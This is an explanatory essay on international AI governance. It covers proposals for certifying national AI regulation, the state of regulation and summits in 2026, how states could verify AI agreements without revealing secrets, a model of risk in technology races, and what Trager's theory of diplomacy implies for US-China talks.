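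A drawback of national inspection is that rivals must trust each state's account of its own companies. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, compared his agency to a company that inspects elevators, and remarked that a sign saying the building's owner had done the inspection might be less credible. The co-authors quote him to explain why a state might invite the IAIO to monitor its companies. The remark applies more strongly to the leading AI states, which the co-authors expect to inspect their own companies. Technical verification might let outsiders check more without learning secrets, although *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cautions that legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles may constrain verification before technical limits do.

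Import bans are also harder to apply to AI than to aircraft. A model is a file that anyone with access can copy, and running it takes much less computing power than training it. A customs officer inspecting a drug cannot tell which model was used to design it. The 2023 report addresses this problem with little more than the hope that trade controls will evolve.

Controls on chips look more practical. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain involve only one to three companies, while each nuclear-related good under export control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. His plan would deny advanced chips to any state whose regulation an international agency had not certified. Chip controls would be less effective against a state that obtained a finished model.

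Reason Foundation's *An international AI regulatory agency would threaten free speech, politicize AI* objects to a related agency proposed by Gary Marcus and Trager's co-author Anka Reuel. It warns that rulers could cite such a body as an outside authority when accusing critics of spreading misinformation. Standards limited to public safety would give them less opportunity to do this. But Trager and his co-authors suggest that the IAIO could eventually address other harms, such as algorithmic bias, and the objection would then be stronger.

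### What exists in late 2026

National regulation, the step on which the others depend, is incomplete. Schwab and colleagues examined 20 jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU. Only 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law, and none of the jurisdictions outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models. Almost all the bodies that evaluate AI lacked the power to act on their findings. Most of these jurisdictions would probably fail an audit of their ability to enforce the standards.

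The United States has moved away from licensing at the federal level. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) explain in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that President Trump's executive order of June 2026 asks developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly disclaims mandatory licensing. If the IAIO required licences and the United States refused them, the strong version would oblige certified states to ban American AI. That would be expensive for them, because the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, compared with about 15% for China.

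Governments already control exports of advanced chips, but they don't base these controls on how well the importing country regulates AI. Pax Silica, a US-led initiative with 24 signatories, aims to secure supply chains for chips and critical minerals. It plans a system to track shipments, starting with a pilot in Panama's ports. The system might one day help enforce conditional market access, although AI safety is not the initiative's purpose.

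No IAIO exists. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier. Chinese officials present it as a platform for cooperation on innovation. A post on Völkerrechtsblog, a site about international law, argues that the organization should be a treaty body with authority to harmonize safety standards and monitor compliance. If it developed that way while the United States built up its own group, two rival clubs might emerge instead of one regime.

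Britain is seeking an agreement on common principles. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported in September that the prime minister was presenting the country as an honest broker. On 30 November Burnham proposed a Manchester Compact, which he hopes to agree during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

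- Humans can tell when AI is going wrong and can step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage risks.
- AI serves good ends, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. These could become the minimum standards that an IAIO would need, but the announcement includes neither certification of states nor trade penalties. The 2023 report assumed that leading states would regulate at home first, whereas the British government wants international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

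Trager and his co-authors had hoped that a global summit would start the process and that states would agree on the regime's structure within six months. They noted that 52 governments had negotiated ICAO's founding convention in about a month in 1944. Governments have since held a series of AI summits, most recently in Paris in 2025 and Delhi in 2026. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026), which Trager co-wrote, credits the series with growing participation but finds that its long-term effect on policy is limited by its informal structures, host-driven agendas and ad hoc secretariat.

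They recommend a permanent secretariat and two tracks of participation, as the group had in a January 2025 memo also called *The Future of the AI Summit Series*. In the memo, the first track brings together countries with significant AI capabilities and their major companies to make decisions on advanced AI. The second is open to more countries and covers AI's benefits and wider effects on society. The first track resembles the small group of major players that an IAIO might begin with, but neither track would certify anyone. Switzerland hopes to host the next summit in the second quarter of 2027, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship*.

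## Verifying AI agreements, and what the theory of diplomacy adds

A government that signs an AI agreement with a rival will want to know what the rival can do, what it is doing and what it intends. Counting the rival's advanced chips helps establish its capability, and checking what those chips compute helps establish its current activity. Neither shows whether the rival plans to abandon the agreement in three years. Trager's theory of diplomacy is about intentions, his later work on verification is about activity, and a model of technology races he published with two co-authors is about capability.

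### Proving compliance without giving up secrets

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) examined which AI agreements states could check. They define verification as any process by which parties to an agreement assess whether the others comply. They call the state that demonstrates its compliance the Prover and the state that checks it the Verifier. Under many agreements, each state would play both roles.

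Some checks do not require the Prover's cooperation. The naval treaties of the early twentieth century had no inspectors because governments thought no one could build a fleet in secret. Satellites can help find large data centers, but they cannot show what the computers inside are doing.

Harack and colleagues consider only agreements with observable consequences. They leave out declarations of belief or intent, which they think can strengthen norms but which nobody can verify. Intentions are the subject of Trager's 2017 book, so the two works hardly overlap.

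The main political difficulty is a conflict between transparency and security. A Prover must reveal enough to show it complies, but what it reveals may help an enemy. Inspectors who visit a base to count nuclear weapons may also learn where the base is vulnerable. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN inspectors because he feared they would expose the security apparatus protecting his regime. Harack and colleagues add in a footnote that an inspection might reveal that a state has been bluffing about its power.

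A state also cannot easily prove that it has no secret project, though it can demonstrate a capability by using it. A Verifier can limit how large a secret project could be by accounting for a scarce input. If a state owns 100,000 advanced chips and can show what 95,000 of them are doing, at most 5,000 are free for forbidden work, unless it has a hidden supply.

The report makes four pessimistic assumptions, so that its proposals would still work if conditions turned out badly:

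- Developers can spread the training of a large model over many data centers with little loss of efficiency.
- Better algorithms may quickly increase what a given amount of computation can achieve.
- Armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.
- Treaties may have to regulate even that secret work in detail.

On these assumptions, Harack and colleagues judged five families of agreement. The table gives their example of each, with two examples for regulation.

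| Family | Example | Verifiable in 2025? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge | Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Transfer resources | Sharing AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources | Working towards an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare for emergencies | Detecting and responding to computational emergencies | No | Maybe |
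| Regulate | Rules for computation in data centers | No | Yes |
| Regulate | Rules for AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The political limits arise because a state that shares knowledge or chips must accept some risk that the recipient will misuse them. Pooling is easier to verify because a joint institution normally shows its members how it uses their contributions. Rules for data centers were unverifiable in 2025 because a state could not credibly show which rules its computations had followed.

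The proposed remedy is a neutral data center that the rivals build and oversee together. The Prover's own facilities would produce sealed records of their work that identify the data without revealing them. The Prover would later bring the data to the neutral site, which would confirm that the data matched the records, run the Verifier's tests and release only the results. The tests would also stay secret, because a test of a model's knowledge of biological weapons may contain dangerous information, and a Prover that knew the questions could prepare its model to pass.

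Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that a modest version is already possible. He cites a demonstration in which the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the nonprofit OpenMined showed how several organizations could inspect a piece of code together and then run it on private data without disclosing the data to each other. Harack thinks existing technology is probably good enough for commercial models, but he would not rely on it if the United States or China tried hard to break it. A system fit for state secrets would take a few years of research, engineering and policymaking. In April 2026 he was still urging governments to start, so the last column of the table depends on an effort that had not seriously begun.

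Sceptics of AI arms control have a good historical case. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that monitoring thorough enough to prove compliance often exposes too much. Harack and colleagues cite the article and concede that, on a pessimistic reading, states have never accepted significant restraint on an important military technology that had no substitute. The United States, for example, gave up biological weapons when it already had nuclear ones. Harack and colleagues reply that the world has changed since then, which is more a hope than an argument. They have better evidence in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which new verification methods helped make possible.

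Even imperfect verification can sustain an agreement. Suppose two states each gain 3 units a year while both comply and 1 unit a year if the agreement collapses. A cheat gains g a year until its partner finds out, which happens with probability p each year. If both states value next year's gains at 90% of this year's, permanent compliance is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. The value of cheating, V, satisfies

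V = g + 0.9[10p + (1 − p)V],

so complying is at least as good when p ≥ (g − 3)/18. If g = 5, an 11% chance of detection each year is enough. If g = 12, the chance must be 50%, and if g is above 21, even certain detection comes too late. The numbers are invented, but they show why an AI system that promised a decisive military advantage would be so hard to regulate by treaty. Faster detection would help, since the cheat would have less time to profit.

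### When knowing a rival's capability is dangerous

In the standard theory of arms races, better information about a rival usually lowers the risk of war. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) found that it can raise the risk when states are racing to build a dangerous new technology.

Their model has two states. Chance gives each a research capability, x, and each then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a state down, so its performance is k = x − s. The probability that state i beats state j is

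e^(m·kᵢ) / (e^(m·kᵢ) + e^(m·kⱼ)).

The number m measures how decisive a lead is. If m is zero, each state is equally likely to win the race, and if m is very large, the state with the better performance is almost certain to win. The winner uses the technology, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for both states. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − η to the loser, where η is the enmity between them, and a disaster is worth 0 to both.

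The danger of openness is easiest to see when both capabilities are public and the better performer always wins. The state that is behind can catch up by cutting safety. But once its own safety falls below 1 − η times the leader's, it does better to let the leader win. The leader can therefore choose the highest level of safety that keeps it level with a rival at that limit. If its advantage in capability is Δ, then

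s = Δ + (1 − η)s, or s = Δ/η,

up to a maximum of 1. With η = 0.9, a lead of 0.45 gives a safety level of 0.5, so disaster is as likely as not. If the lead shrinks to 0.09, the chance of disaster is 90%. If it is 0.9 or more, the leader takes no risk at all.

When each state knows only its own capability, the risk comes mainly from weak states that cut corners because they expect to be behind. In a simulation with high enmity, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge was more dangerous than private knowledge when m was above about 6, and safer when m was lower. States that did not know even their own capability took no more risk than those that did, because they could not tell whether cutting corners would benefit them. The risk also rose if the loser's tests, and not only the winner's, could cause a disaster.

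One historical example that Emery-Xu and colleagues use is the missile race between the United States and the Soviet Union. In 1957 Khrushchev announced that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping to persuade the United States that it was too far behind to compete. The US Air Force already believed that the Soviets were far ahead, and the United States sped up its own missile production. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the race might not have happened if the Soviet Union had credibly disclosed its real capability. The episode also resembles what Trager's theory of diplomacy calls a breach, since the United States took Khrushchev's words seriously and armed. This comparison is an inference that the article does not make.

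Under the model, openness about AI looks riskier now than in 2023. The article warned against hype over language models because experts then thought human-level AI was decades away. It also associated uncertain progress with a low m. AI has since advanced much faster than those experts expected. If a small lead now matters more, two rivals that learned they were evenly matched might take greater risks. The kind of verification Harack describes could avoid some of this danger, because it could confirm that a rival was following a rule without revealing how capable its AI models were.

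The model takes what each state knows as given and does not let the states make agreements. Trager and Eoghan Stafford's *The IAEA Solution* allows for an agreement in which the lagging state gives up one kind of technology and the leading state shares other discoveries in return.

### What the documents connect

Little in the written record links Trager's theory of diplomacy to his work on AI. The bibliography of the 2025 verification report lists neither *Diplomacy* nor his articles on the subject. The technology-race article does not cite them either, although it cites Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the starting point of Trager's theory. Trager and colleagues modelled their 2023 certification proposal on existing international bodies rather than on his theory.

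Trager discussed that report in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Robert Trager on International AI Governance and Cybersecurity at AI Companies* (2023). The published list of twelve topics includes verifying compliance and the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself alarm another. Private diplomacy is not on the list, though it may have come up.

Trager has studied both diplomacy and AI. In 2020, the contributors' notes to Maddux and colleagues' roundtable on *Diplomacy* already listed the strategic implications of AI among his current research projects. But the idea that certification or inspection puts his theory of diplomacy into practice is a reader's inference.

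### Whether accepting inspection would reveal sincerity

One can still ask what the theory would imply. The argument that follows is an inference, with invented numbers. Suppose that joining an inspected regime brings a state benefits worth B, such as access to markets, and that inspections cost it t in lost secrecy. A sincere state joins if B > t. An insincere state has a forbidden project worth G, which it can pursue freely if it stays out. If it joins, inspectors find and stop the project with probability p, and the state also suffers a penalty L. Its gain from joining is therefore

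B − t − p(G + L).

Only sincere states join when B lies between t and t + p(G + L). This is the separation condition from Trager's theory, applied to a different choice, whether to join. With t = 2, G = 4, L = 6 and p = 0.5, B must be between 2 and 7. If inspectors catch only one cheat in ten (p = 0.1), the upper limit falls to 3.

The 2023 proposal would use trade to make joining attractive to every state. If it succeeded, the benefit of joining, B, would be large, and insincere states would join along with sincere ones. Membership would then be poor evidence of a state's intentions, even if the rules did much good. A regime can keep the benefits high and still deter cheats, but only with better inspections or heavier penalties.

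A refusal to join is also ambiguous, because a sincere state with valuable secrets may have a t greater than B. Technology that protects secrets would lower t, which would give sincere states less reason to refuse and make a refusal more suspicious. It would not widen the range in which only sincere states join, because the width of that range is p(G + L).

Fearon's theory explains much of this just as well as Trager's does. Setting up a regulator and admitting inspectors burden a state however its rivals respond, so they are partly costly signals. Trager's distinctive claim is about private talk, and in AI governance it would apply mainly to the negotiations before an agreement.

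A government might, for example, insist privately on intrusive inspections even though its rival would accept lighter ones. Trager's reasoning about the scope of a demand implies that the government thereby shows it cares about inspection, because it risks losing the lighter agreement. But a government that wants no agreement loses nothing if the talks fail, and it could make the same demand because it expects a refusal. The demand is therefore informative only if the rival already believes the government would value the lighter agreement.

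### Talks between the United States and China

American and Chinese officials held their governments' first talks devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024. Afterwards, the White House said it had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese foreign ministry said it had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. Each government would probably have made these complaints whether or not it wanted an agreement, so they are weak evidence of its intentions. Officials may have said more revealing things in private, and Trager's theory is about those private remarks.

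In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Harack and colleagues exclude declarations of this kind as unverifiable. A government that secretly planned to automate such decisions would have had little to lose by making the same declaration. The statement may strengthen a norm, but it does not distinguish sincere governments from insincere ones.

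In May 2026 the two countries agreed in Beijing to hold a dialogue on AI. Agreeing to talk is also weak evidence, because it obliges neither side to give anything up. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues thought the divide between the countries widened over the following summer, when China's World AI Cooperation Organization gained its first signatories.

If such groupings give each government a better alternative to a bilateral agreement, large demands become less informative. In the earlier example of a state choosing between a full demand and a compromise, an unresolved state valued no concession at 2 and did better to propose the compromise when a = 0.2 and b = 0.4. If it instead values no concession at 4, demanding everything is worth 4.8 and proposing the compromise is worth 4.6, so the unresolved state bluffs by demanding everything.

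A private offer could be a better test of the theory. Suppose one government offered to open its largest civilian data centers to joint monitoring, on terms the other was likely to accept. A government with a forbidden project in those data centers would hesitate to risk making that offer. Historians would need internal records, like the British ones Trager studied, to learn whether the offer had changed the other side's beliefs, and governments seldom release such records quickly.

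Marcus Holmes's objection about time is especially serious for AI. He observed in the roundtable that most of Trager's cases concern what a state would do within days, weeks or months. Over the life of a nuclear programme, he argued, a state's intentions may change, so its rival may not trust what it has inferred today. The American administration that sent officials to Geneva left office eight months later. Trager agreed that scholars have neglected such long-term processes, and he expects international orders to "continually reconstitute themselves through diplomatic interaction", but this does not solve the problem. Regular inspections are a more practical answer because they can detect a change of policy that nobody foresaw, though they help only if the other side has time to react.

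Holmes doubts that rivals agree on which demands are large, and the same doubt applies to AI. American officials might see the monitoring of data centers as a modest request, while Chinese officials might see it as licensed espionage. They could also disagree about how large a Chinese request for advanced chips is.

Todd Hall objected that Trager's evidence comes from European diplomats who had long practice at the same game and broadly agreed on its rules. The Bolsheviks, by contrast, did not at first agree with other governments on what game they were playing. Hall noted that Trager had conceded in the book that his findings depend on "particular international cultures". Trager replied that rationalist accounts are proposals about one kind of social world, which scholars should compare with others.

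The United States and China have far more diplomatic experience with each other than the Bolsheviks had with their rivals in 1917. But in their accounts of the Geneva meeting, the United States stressed misuse of AI and China stressed restrictions on access to it. Until they agree on what they are bargaining over, each will find it hard to judge how much the other is asking for.
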